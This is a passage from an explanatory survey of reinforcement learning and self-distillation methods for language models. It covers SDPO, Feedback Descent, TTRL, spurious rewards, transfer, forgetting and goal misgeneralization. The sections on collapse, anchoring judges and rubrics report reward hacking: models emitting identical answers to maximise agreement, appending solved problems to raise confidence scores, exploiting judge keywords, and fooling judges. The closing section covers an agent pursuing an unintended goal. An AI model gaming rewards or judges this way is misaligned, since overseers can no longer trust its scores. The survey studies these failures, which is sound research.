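A tenth of the way from 0.275 to 0.325 is 0.280, as in the table. The student still becomes more likely to give the bad answer, because the teacher is more likely to give it, but the student gains more from the excellent answer than it loses from the bad one. The guarantee requires small steps and a teacher that is better on average than the student, so it doesn't hold when the feedback misleads the model.

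DistIL also assigns credit differently. SDPO compares student and teacher one token at a time, so it can miss an early choice that causes problems later. If the teacher assigns a reasonable probability to a solution's first step but a low probability to everything the student writes after it, SDPO corrects only the later steps. DistIL adds the later disagreement to the loss for the first step, so the model can learn to avoid that step.

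In practice, DistIL improves only modestly on SDPO. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. Across four sciences, the Qwen model averaged 76.1% with DistIL and 73.0% with SDPO after five hours of training. SDPO was also less stable. In biology, its chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right fell markedly after about 100 steps.

The contrast with GRPO was sharpest on 738 mathematics problems selected because they were extremely hard. A 4-billion-weight Qwen model had failed many of them in all of 512 attempts. GRPO left the model's score on AIME 2025 unchanged at 50.3%, because it had no successes to learn from. DistIL, whose teacher could see reference solutions, raised the score to 55.3%. SDPO had the same solutions but lowered the score slightly, to 49.6%, and imitating the solutions directly lowered it to 43.1%. Written solutions can teach a model something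 that rewards can't, but whether they help or harm depends on how the model is trained on them.

Agrawal and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that self-distillation can damage reasoning by suppressing a model's uncertainty. This suggests that the brevity of SDPO's answers may not be purely a strength. Hübotter and colleagues found that these answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, with far fewer phrases like "Hmm" and "Wait". Some of GRPO's extra text was useless, and one answer repeated the same calculation four times. But a teacher that is given the solution expresses little uncertainty, and a student trained to imitate it may stop checking its work when no solution is provided.

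*SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* points out that a token can get a large advantage only because the teacher would have worded the sentence differently. This is noise, so Millidge's argument about noise in pretraining applies to written feedback too.

There is less evidence about large models. Hübotter and colleagues' main results come from models with at most 8 billion weights. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (July 2026) described self-distillation with a 35-billion-weight Qwen model on a single machine with eight processors. The model learned to reason more briefly without losing accuracy, and training used no task reward. This shows that the method can run at this size, but not that feedback teaches larger models new skills faster.

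### Revising text instead of weights

Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and use feedback to improve a piece of text, such as a prompt, a program or the written formula of a molecule. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* describes one such method, Feedback Descent. An evaluator comments on each candidate, and a language model reads the comments on the best candidates so far and writes a new candidate. This repeats for up to 1,000 rounds.

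The lab used Feedback Descent to design molecules that bind to a chosen protein. A docking program estimates how strongly each molecule binds. A reinforcement learning method would receive only a number based on that estimate, but the evaluator in Feedback Descent also lists the molecule's properties. In one comparison, the first molecule is more suitable as a drug but binds less well, because it lacks a chemical group that lets the second attach to the protein. A chemist would try adding that group to the first molecule. With this kind of feedback, Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking runs on average than REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method made for designing molecules.

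GEPA improves prompts in a similar way. It keeps a collection of prompts, and a language model reads records of what went wrong and proposes changes. *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the method, reports better results than GRPO with up to 35 times fewer attempts. On four tasks, Feedback Descent did about as well as GEPA and better than GRPO.

These savings are large partly because a sentence can change a model's behaviour immediately. If a model keeps failing to check the second of two documents, one line in the prompt may fix it, while a policy gradient learner would need many attempts to find and strengthen the same habit. But the model must already be able to follow the instruction, just as a person who has memorized a driving manual may still be unable to drive. When Song and colleagues tried Feedback Descent on Knights and Knaves, the Llama model scored 5.5%, slightly below where it started,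 whereas training the weights on comments brought it above 80%. On a story-writing test, Feedback Descent scored 8.25 out of 10 and GRPO 6.83, presumably because a prompt can describe what readers like more easily than it can supply a missing skill.

Feedback stored as text also takes up space in the prompt. In experiments on very hard problems, Hübotter and colleagues gave one model the accumulated feedback from its earlier attempts instead of changing its weights. It found solutions in 36% of runs, compared with 53% for SDPO. After roughly 1,000 attempts, the feedback no longer fitted in the prompt, so the software dropped the oldest comments. SDPO can keep learning because it stores what it learns in the weights. Stanford AI Lab points out that text also has an advantage, since adding a note doesn't disturb what the model already knows.

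Designing a molecule with Feedback Descent doesn't make the language model more skilled at designing the next one, either. The method only finds a good answer to the current problem in few attempts. To carry anything over to later problems, the method would have to save its notes, and the model would have to apply them correctly to a new protein.

### The cost of each attempt

Most of these gains are reductions in the number of attempts, but each attempt costs more. A method that needs a quarter as many attempts saves money only if each attempt costs less than four times as much.

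SDPO easily passes this test in most cases. Its extra step is rereading an answer, which is much faster than writing one because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The extra time matters more for small models with short answers, which take little time to write. On-policy distillation divides the computation more evenly between teacher and student. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the teacher's grading took slightly more computation than everything the student did. Song and colleagues' method can require two answers and a comment from a much larger model for each problem, so better results per problem don't necessarily mean that the method uses less computation.

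Whether written feedback is worth paying for also depends on how expensive each attempt is. Stanford AI Lab notes that research agents run for 5 to 30 minutes per task. Paying for a few hundred words of feedback makes sense if it avoids several of those runs. It makes less sense for a puzzle that a small model can attempt in seconds and a program can check for almost nothing.

The lab also argues that evaluators have already done the thinking by the time they give a score, and only need to write it down. This is true of a programmer who has just found a bug, but less true of someone who can see at a glance that an answer is wrong, or which of two is better, and would have to work to explain why. Error messages are attractive because nobody has to write them. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues counted comments, not the minutes people spent on them, so their comparison with choices between two paths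 doesn't show which kind of feedback saves people more time.

They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target. Ten comments raised its reward by 40%, while ten choices between pairs of videos helped much less. Between comments, the arm practised against a reward model built from people's comments. It made tens of thousands of attempts in all, far more than a person would need.

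## Using a model's own judgement as its reward

Some methods compute the reward entirely from the model's own output, with no information from a checker, critic or teacher. They are the closest machine counterpart to the people who improved at a visual task without being told whether they were right. SDPO also has the model reread its own answers, but it gives the model outside feedback to read alongside them.

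### Grades, votes and confidence

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-weight Llama model grade its own answers. It wrote four answers to each prompt and scored each out of 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Training then made the best answer more likely relative to the worst, and the improved model wrote and graded the next batch. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round and to 20.4% after two.

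The model had human help at the start, learning from 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. It didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it had mainly learned to make better use of what it already knew.

Later methods dropped the written grade. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question 64 times. The method treats the most common final answer as correct and gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that matches it. The model practises on the test questions themselves but never sees the correct answers.

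Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use the model's confidence in its tokens. Their method, Intuitor, scores an answer o by its self-certainty:

self-certainty = −(1 / |o||V|) Σᵢ Σⱼ log( |V| · pᵢ(j) )

Here |o| is the number of tokens in the answer, |V| is the number in the vocabulary, and pᵢ(j) is the probability the model gives to token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a position where each had a probability of 0.25 would score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 2.08. Intuitor averages these scores over the whole answer and uses the average as the reward in GRPO, without checking whether the answer is right.

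### When a vote teaches the right answer

Suppose a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. Its average speed is 40 km/h, but it is easy to answer 45 by mistake. The table shows three ways eight attempts could turn out (the numbers are invented).

| | Answers | Winning answer | Advantage of a right attempt | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 40 (five times), 30, 45, 50 | 40 | +0.375 | 8 of 8 |
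| Shared mistake | 40 (three times), 45 (five times) | 45 | −0.625 | 0 of 8 |
| Scattered | 40, 45 (twice), 20, 30, 50, 60, 90 | 45 | −0.25 | 5 of 8 |

A majority vote among the model's attempts gives the same rewards as an answer key when most of the attempts are right. If most of them share a mistake, the vote rewards that mistake, and training makes the right answer less likely.

Repeating the process makes the winner more dominant. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if the winning answer has probability p, a complete update would change it to

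p′ = cp / (cp + 1 − p)

where c is greater than 1 and depends on how strongly training holds the model back from changing. This multiplies the winner's odds by c. If c is 2, five such updates raise the probability of the right answer from 63% to 98% in the first case, and lower it from 38% to 2% in the second. Real updates go only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that they lead to the same place as long as the winning answer doesn't change.

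Zuo and colleagues call the scattered case a "lucky hit". The vote is wrong, but most of the other attempts are wrong too and correctly get 0. When a Qwen model started training on AIME 2024, the vote was right on 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

That second figure is less reassuring than it seems, because whenever the vote is wrong, every attempt that gets a reward of 1 is wrong and any right attempt gets 0. A better explanation for why training still helps is that the pass rate can't fall far on questions the model nearly always gets wrong. In the table, the pass rate can rise by 37.5 percentage points in the first case but fall by only 12.5 in the scattered one. A shared mistake does more damage, because it can lower the pass rate from 37.5% to zero.

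### Gains compared with training on true answers

With TTRL, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On MATH-500, its progress closely followed that of a model trained on the true answers to the same test questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. A smaller Qwen model gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 questions but only 17 on the hardest.

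TTRL can also make a model more accurate than its original majority votes. On problems from AMC, another American school competition, the smaller model's average attempt after training was more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote before training. The proof by He and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the winning answer to each question never changes, and practice on one question can change the winner on another. They trained a model separately on six problems for which the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two problems it hadn't practised went from wrong to right.

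Zhao and colleagues compared voting and confidence with true answers by training a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on 7,500 mathematics problems.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding confidence worked slightly less well than rewarding true answers in mathematics, but it was the only reward that improved programming, which the model hadn't practised. It also worked faster at first. After ten steps, Intuitor had reached 61.8% on MATH-500, compared with 59.6% for GRPO with true answers. One likely reason is that confidence scores almost never tie, so the model changes even when all its attempts at a problem fail. But Intuitor's scores on both mathematics tests were slightly lower at the end of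 training than after ten steps.

These methods reduce the need for labels but not the number of attempts. TTRL went through the 30 AIME questions 80 times with 64 attempts at each, or about 150,000 attempts. A model that judges itself is still far less efficient than Sutskever's teenage driver.

### Collapse

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained a similar Qwen model for longer with agreement as the reward. With two sets of problems, the model's best scores matched those from training on true answers. With the harder set of about 17,000 problems from *DAPO*, its accuracy on other tests rose for 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on true answers kept improving it.

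After the collapse, the model wrote what looked like random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This earns a high reward because a model that answers "1" to everything always produces matching answers. Agreement rose suddenly as accuracy fell. The people who grew more confident about symbols without becoming more accurate showed a much milder version of the same problem.

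He et al. tested five rewards based on confidence or agreement and found that nearly all settings eventually failed. Rewarding the total probability of an answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model has written it several times. Self-certainty and voting lasted longest, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

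In runs of 600 steps, training remained stable with up to 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model with few problems soon settles on an answer to each, after which the reward stops changing the model, whereas a constant supply of new problems favours a general habit, such as always giving the same answer. Agreement is therefore a more suitable reward for tuning a model to a small set of questions than for training it on a large one.

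How long a model can train before it collapses also depends on what it had learned beforehand. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, with its confidence as the reward, its confidence in its original answer rose in 22 cases, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

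### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of Qwen mathematics model with rewards that contained less and less information. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that was the model's most common | 24.1 |
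| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any final answer in a box | 13.8 |

A reward decided by coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do. Much of it came from writing Python code while solving a problem and guessing the code's output without running it. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. It got 61% of those right, but only 28% of the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the score by 15 points without any training.

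Random rewards can favour a model's existing behaviour because GRPO limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. Suppose GRPO stops changing a probability once it has moved by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72, but it can rise to 1, because the upper limit of 1.08 is out of reach. A token at 0.1 has to stay between 0.08 and 0.12. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer helped reliably. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise concludes that such updates mainly change how varied the model's output is.

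Memorization may explain some of the gains too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to test questions that leaked into the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how spurious rewards activate memorized shortcuts. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and rewards based on them had a clear advantage.

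These results weaken many claims about self-generated rewards. If a model improves by 20 points when rewarded for its own confidence, random rewards might have produced the same gain. Most of the spurious rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse, and when Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on those models, it often failed too. The later conference version of *Spurious Rewards* therefore recommends testing several model families and including a spurious reward as a control.

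Some self-generated rewards pass this test. Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards made training collapse in their setup, while self-certainty brought steady gains, including on Llama and OLMo models. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026), a model improved when it scored its reasoning against criteria it had written, but not when the scores were random. Zuo and colleagues report that TTRL raised a Llama model's MATH-500 score from 48.6% to 63.7%, despite Shao's failures with Llama models.

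Passing the test shows that the reward carries useful information, but that information was already in the model. A model that finds the right answer in 30 of 64 attempts can learn to find it in one. This helps its users, but it is a much weaker achievement than learning something the model could not work out before. To show that a model has learned something new, researchers would need problems that the original model fails even after a great many attempts, with solutions it could not have memorized.

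### Keeping the judgement anchored

Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by taking all the votes from the original model before training. Training became much more stable and worked about as well. Training only on the third of the problems where the original model's answers were most consistent delayed the collapse. A simpler remedy is to stop training when accuracy falls on a small set of problems with known answers.

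Freezing the judge had the opposite effect on Intuitor. When the original model scored confidence throughout, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to add an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its confidence score but ruined its accuracy. Letting the judge change along with the model prevented this. The two findings are compatible because Shafayat's group froze a list of answers, which the model's writing can't affect, while Zhao's group froze a scorer whose scores still depended on what the model wrote.

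Updating a judge doesn't necessarily make it worse. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge trained alongside the model improved from 92.6% to 94.0% on a standard test. But a fixed test can't measure how well a judge resists answers that a model has learned to tailor to it.

A judge may do better if it solves the problem first. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a small Qwen judge that accepted 72% of wrong answers after training had made those answers more persuasive. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first and then compare the two. This worked because the judge could solve 97% of the problems itself. Using these stricter verdicts as the reward left the trained model's accuracy about the same, so making the judge harder to fool was not enough to improve the model.

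Rubrics divide the judgement into separate criteria. The reward is usually a weighted sum,

r = Σₖ wₖ sₖ

where sₖ is the answer's score on criterion k and wₖ is that criterion's weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes reward hacking here as overfitting to a brittle rubric. A model that writes its own rubric could also choose criteria that are easy to meet. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) therefore adds a second score from a reference rubric that the model didn't write.

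Rubrics and judges need testing on more cases than those used to tune them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 cases used for tuning, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. The judge also favoured certain keywords, and an automatic system for improving prompts learned to put them in a standard introduction to every explanation.

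Several 2026 methods look for votes that are likely to be wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the winning answer to each question is and how often that answer changes, and intervenes before the right answer disappears. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses outside tools to check the votes, so that a popular wrong answer can lose. In the speed example, a short calculation would be enough to reject 45, however many attempts agreed on it.

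He and colleagues expect self-judgement to help most on tasks where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with simple arithmetic. The model checked its own solutions, and its verdicts became less accurate around step 200 as it began to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model kept getting better at the puzzle. A version that was better at following instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%, and its success depended less on the wording of the checking prompt.

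## Whether the learned skill transfers and lasts

In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The agent's scores collapsed when they made small changes to the game, such as moving the paddle a little higher or adding a wall that the ball couldn't break. It had learned to play well without learning anything as general as "keep the paddle under the ball". People also slow down when familiar cues change, but only much larger changes than these confused Dubey's players.

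That agent started from random weights. A language model knows far more before its first reward, so its skills might survive such changes better.

### New rules and new pictures

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers. The comparison used a Llama model with 11 billion weights and two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets, using compass words such as "north" in training and words such as "left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

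The researchers also changed the model's inputs between training and testing. They trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones, and trained it on routes in New York and tested it on routes in other cities.

| What changed in the test | Before | After RL | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards shown in pictures | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
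| Direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, streets shown in pictures | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows on direction words show the share of single steps that were correct. In every row, reinforcement learning improved results, though only slightly on new card values, and imitation made them worse.

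The RL runs started from a model that had already had some imitation training, so the two methods weren't complete alternatives. Without that training, every RL run on the card game failed, because the original model rambled and its answers earned no useful rewards. RL also couldn't fix a model that had had too much imitation training.

Besides the reward, the RL model also received a program's verbal comments on each answer and could then try again. On the card game with new values, Chu and colleagues found a gain of only 0.5 percentage points when training allowed one check per hand, and 6 points when it allowed ten. More checks also mean more chances to succeed, but some of the transfer probably came from the feedback and retries rather than from the reward alone.

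In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure of imitation and traced it to training on instructions that never changed. They gave models new instructions but scored the answers by the old ones. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the models did almost as well as on the original task, which showed that they could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore the instructions. When the researchers varied the instructions across training examples, most of the problem disappeared.

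Worked reasoning in the examples also helped with harder puzzles, such as larger grids with more boxes. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning (RL). However, the worked reasoning came from a model already trained with RL on each task, so finding good solutions still depended largely on rewards.

Transfer also depends on the amount of practice. In earlier comparisons, imitation often got one solution per question while RL made eight attempts. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. RL raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitating one correct solution per question did less well, but imitating as many attempts as RL had used, about 138,000, did about as well as RL. Of those attempts, 98,000 had wrong final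 answers, but they may have helped because they contained some correct steps.

The best mixture took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained version of the same model and 10% from a stronger model, and training on it produced better transfer than RL did. This undermines the claim that a model can only memorize when it learns by imitation, but it doesn't show that a developer could do without RL.

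Some of the apparent transfer from RL may also come from better answer formatting, which can affect test scores. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the original model scored 9.2%, the RL-trained model 45.7%, and one trained on the stronger model's solutions 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that this last model often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

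### Keeping old skills

Training on a new task can damage abilities a model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a robot model to pick up a can. At the same accuracy on the new task, RL damaged old skills much less than imitation did.

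The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones:

KL(π₀ ‖ π), averaged over the questions in the new task

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and KL measures the distance between two sets of probabilities, as in SDPO. Suppose the model is shown a picture of an even digit and has to name any even digit, and the picture shows a 4. The table gives the model's probabilities for three possible answers (the numbers are invented).

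| | "4" | "8" | "9" | Chance of being right | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 70% | 0 |
| After RL | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.78 |
| After imitating examples that say "8" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% | 3.25 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time. RL rewards "4" and "8" equally, so it mostly strengthens whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, while imitation has to move the model to whichever answer the examples use.

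The measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small network trained on a task like this, and 71% in the language models. Changes in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well.

Two further experiments suggest that how far training moves a model from its original answers matters more than the choice of algorithm. In the first, a small network that imitated the correct labels calculated to be closest to its original answers forgot even less than one trained with RL. In the second, the language model trained only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and kept its old skills about as well as with GRPO. So imitation does little damage if the examples resemble what the model would have written. Nobody yet knows why moving further on a new task harms old skills, or whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

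This makes self-distillation attractive for learning from examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a method much like SDPO, except that the teacher reads an expert's example instead of feedback. On a tool-use task, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems unaided and 100% with an example in its prompt. Yet its answers with the example differed from its original behaviour about half as much as those of a model trained by ordinary imitation.

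The researchers then taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. The model kept all three skills when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary imitation each skill faded as soon as training moved on to the next.

It also learned new facts more thoroughly than ordinary imitation did. After training on questions about natural disasters from 2025, it correctly answered 98% of questions that required the facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, compared with 80% for ordinary imitation.

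Self-distillation took about four times as long as imitation, and models still lost some old abilities. With a 3-billion-weight model, it did worse than imitation because the model learned too little from examples in its prompt to be a good teacher. Student models also picked up odd habits, such as starting answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Learning three skills in a row is promising, but people keep adding skills for decades.

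### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL keeps a model close to its original behaviour, it may not be teaching the model anything new. One way to check is to give the original model many tries. If its pass rate on a problem is p, its chance of solving the problem at least once in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose training raises the pass rate on problem A from 30% to 90%, but lowers it on problem B from 2% to 0. Averaged over the two problems, the results look like this:

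| | Right on one try | Right at least once in 128 tries | Right five times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 96% | 0.1% |
| After training | 45% | 50% | 30% |

The model has become much more useful for getting one good answer, but less useful when someone can check 128 answers and keep the best.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RL-trained models with their original versions in mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the original versions solved more when both were given tens or hundreds. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 tries fell.

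Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to the hardest school word problems it solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, so lucky guesses don't explain its success. The original model also gave high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained model wrote. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its original version at every number of tries. The researchers concluded that RLVR had made existing abilities easier to reach without adding new ones.

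Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that training needs to last longer. They reported that prolonged RL produced solutions that the original model couldn't find even with many tries. NVIDIA, whose researchers developed ProRL, later reported that the gains plateaued and described a successor, BroRL, which makes more attempts at each problem.

By 2026, several groups had looked separately at the problems a model gains and loses during training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the original model had failed in 256 tries. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but others that had been solvable no longer were, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise warns that training can erase rare correct solutions while average accuracy rises, and recommends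 reporting how many problems a model has lost.

Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the training problems. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on different subsets of the MATH problems. The table shows how many test problems the model could solve within 128 tries after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
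|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| Easy | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems roughly preserved the range of problems the model could solve, while training on the other sets narrowed it. The gains of about one point or less are too small to mean much alone. When training on hard problems continued for 2,048 steps, the model solved more and more of the problems that the original model had always failed, but it lost the ability to solve easier ones and its overall score fell.

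A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails in 128 tries. If its true pass rate is 0.5%, it will fail all 128 about half the time, and another 128 tries would often include a success. Some problems would therefore count as "newly solved" even without training. Chance can't easily explain why the number of newly solved problems kept rising as training continued, or why training on all the problems helped less.

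Nguyen and colleagues argue that their result reconciles the two sides. The model's gains are hidden on familiar mathematics because it has many old abilities to lose there, but they are visible on unfamiliar tasks, where it has little to lose. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the original model already suited the task.

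Some evidence still supports the sceptical view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR improved arithmetic by changing what models output, while leaving their internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues found that a simple linear approximation around the original weights reproduced RL-trained models almost exactly. They also point to the small share of weights that RL changes, but this is weaker evidence because Shenfeld and colleagues traced the same pattern to rounding. When Shenfeld's team used more precise numbers, the updates were no longer sparse and the model performed just as well.

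RLVR now seems able to add abilities sometimes, but with ordinary settings and a mixed set of problems, it mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. That still saves users many attempts, and this pattern fits Millidge's view that rewards work best when little remains to be learned.

### Why abilities are uneven

Sutskever told Patel about a model that scores well on difficult tests but introduces a second bug when asked to fix one. When told about the second bug, it brings back the first.

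In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that the small amount of information in each reward is enough to learn a narrow task in great depth, but not to improve at many things at once. DeepMind's early Atari agents usually became worse at learning one game after training on another, and its Go program could beat any human but couldn't play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically chosen, so progress on one test usually meant progress elsewhere. Ord expects progress to carry over less as RL takes up more of training.

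Patel puts more weight on which behaviour the reward strengthens. A model might solve a programming problem by recognizing its type and applying a familiar trick, or by first considering which approach is best. Both earn the same reward if the program passes its tests. The trick is much more common in the model's early attempts, so training strengthens it until the more general approach hardly ever appears. The model can then win programming contests but still leave obvious problems in a large codebase.

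Sutskever suspects that the choice of tasks is part of the problem. Companies want good test scores when they release a model, so they create training tasks that resemble the tests. He compares such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student does well after only 100 hours and will probably have the better career. Poor generalization makes the problem worse, because skill on the chosen tasks transfers too little to other work. He also suggests, less seriously, that RL may make models too single-minded.

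These explanations can all be partly right, but experiments could separate them. If the amount of information is the main limit, richer feedback on the same tasks should improve other skills more, even with the same amount of computing. If shortcuts are the main problem, changing the tasks so that the shortcuts fail, much as Lin's group did by varying instructions, should help more. To test Sutskever's point about task choice, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same number of tasks, one on tasks that resemble popular tests and the other on tasks from ordinary work. If both copies' skills remained uneven, poor generalization would be the better explanation.

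None of the three cites an experiment like these. Hou found that mathematics training helped with a dozen other kinds of task, which counts against a strong version of Ord's view, although formatting may account for some of the improvement.

### Right once and right every time

An uneven model can also give different answers to the same question. This matters to anyone who relies on a model for the same job every day, because small error rates add up. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are random, it has an 86% chance of being right five times in a row.

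RL can make a model more consistent by pushing its pass rates close to 100%. Yue and colleagues found that after RLVR, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model solved more of the Minerva problems nearly every time and fewer of them only occasionally. But the number of problems it never solved also rose, as with problem B in the example above.

A model that answers one version of a question correctly every time can still fail when the wording changes. Lin's imitation-trained models did well with their usual instructions but did not follow new ones.

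## Whether the learner pursues the intended goal

A learner can also keep its skill in a new situation but use it to pursue the wrong goal. This is harder to notice than a loss of skill because the behaviour still looks competent. It can happen even when the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted.

### One reward, several goals

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on randomly generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the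 level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

Nothing was wrong with the reward. During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same moves and earned the same points. If a learner treated the two goals as hypotheses, each level would change the odds of "coin" against "end" as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(rewards | coin) / P(rewards | end)

Running right and reaching the coin predict the same rewards on these levels, so the likelihood ratio between the two goals is 1, and a million more such levels would leave the odds unchanged. The goal the agent learns then depends on which is easier to learn, and running right seems easier than recognizing a coin.

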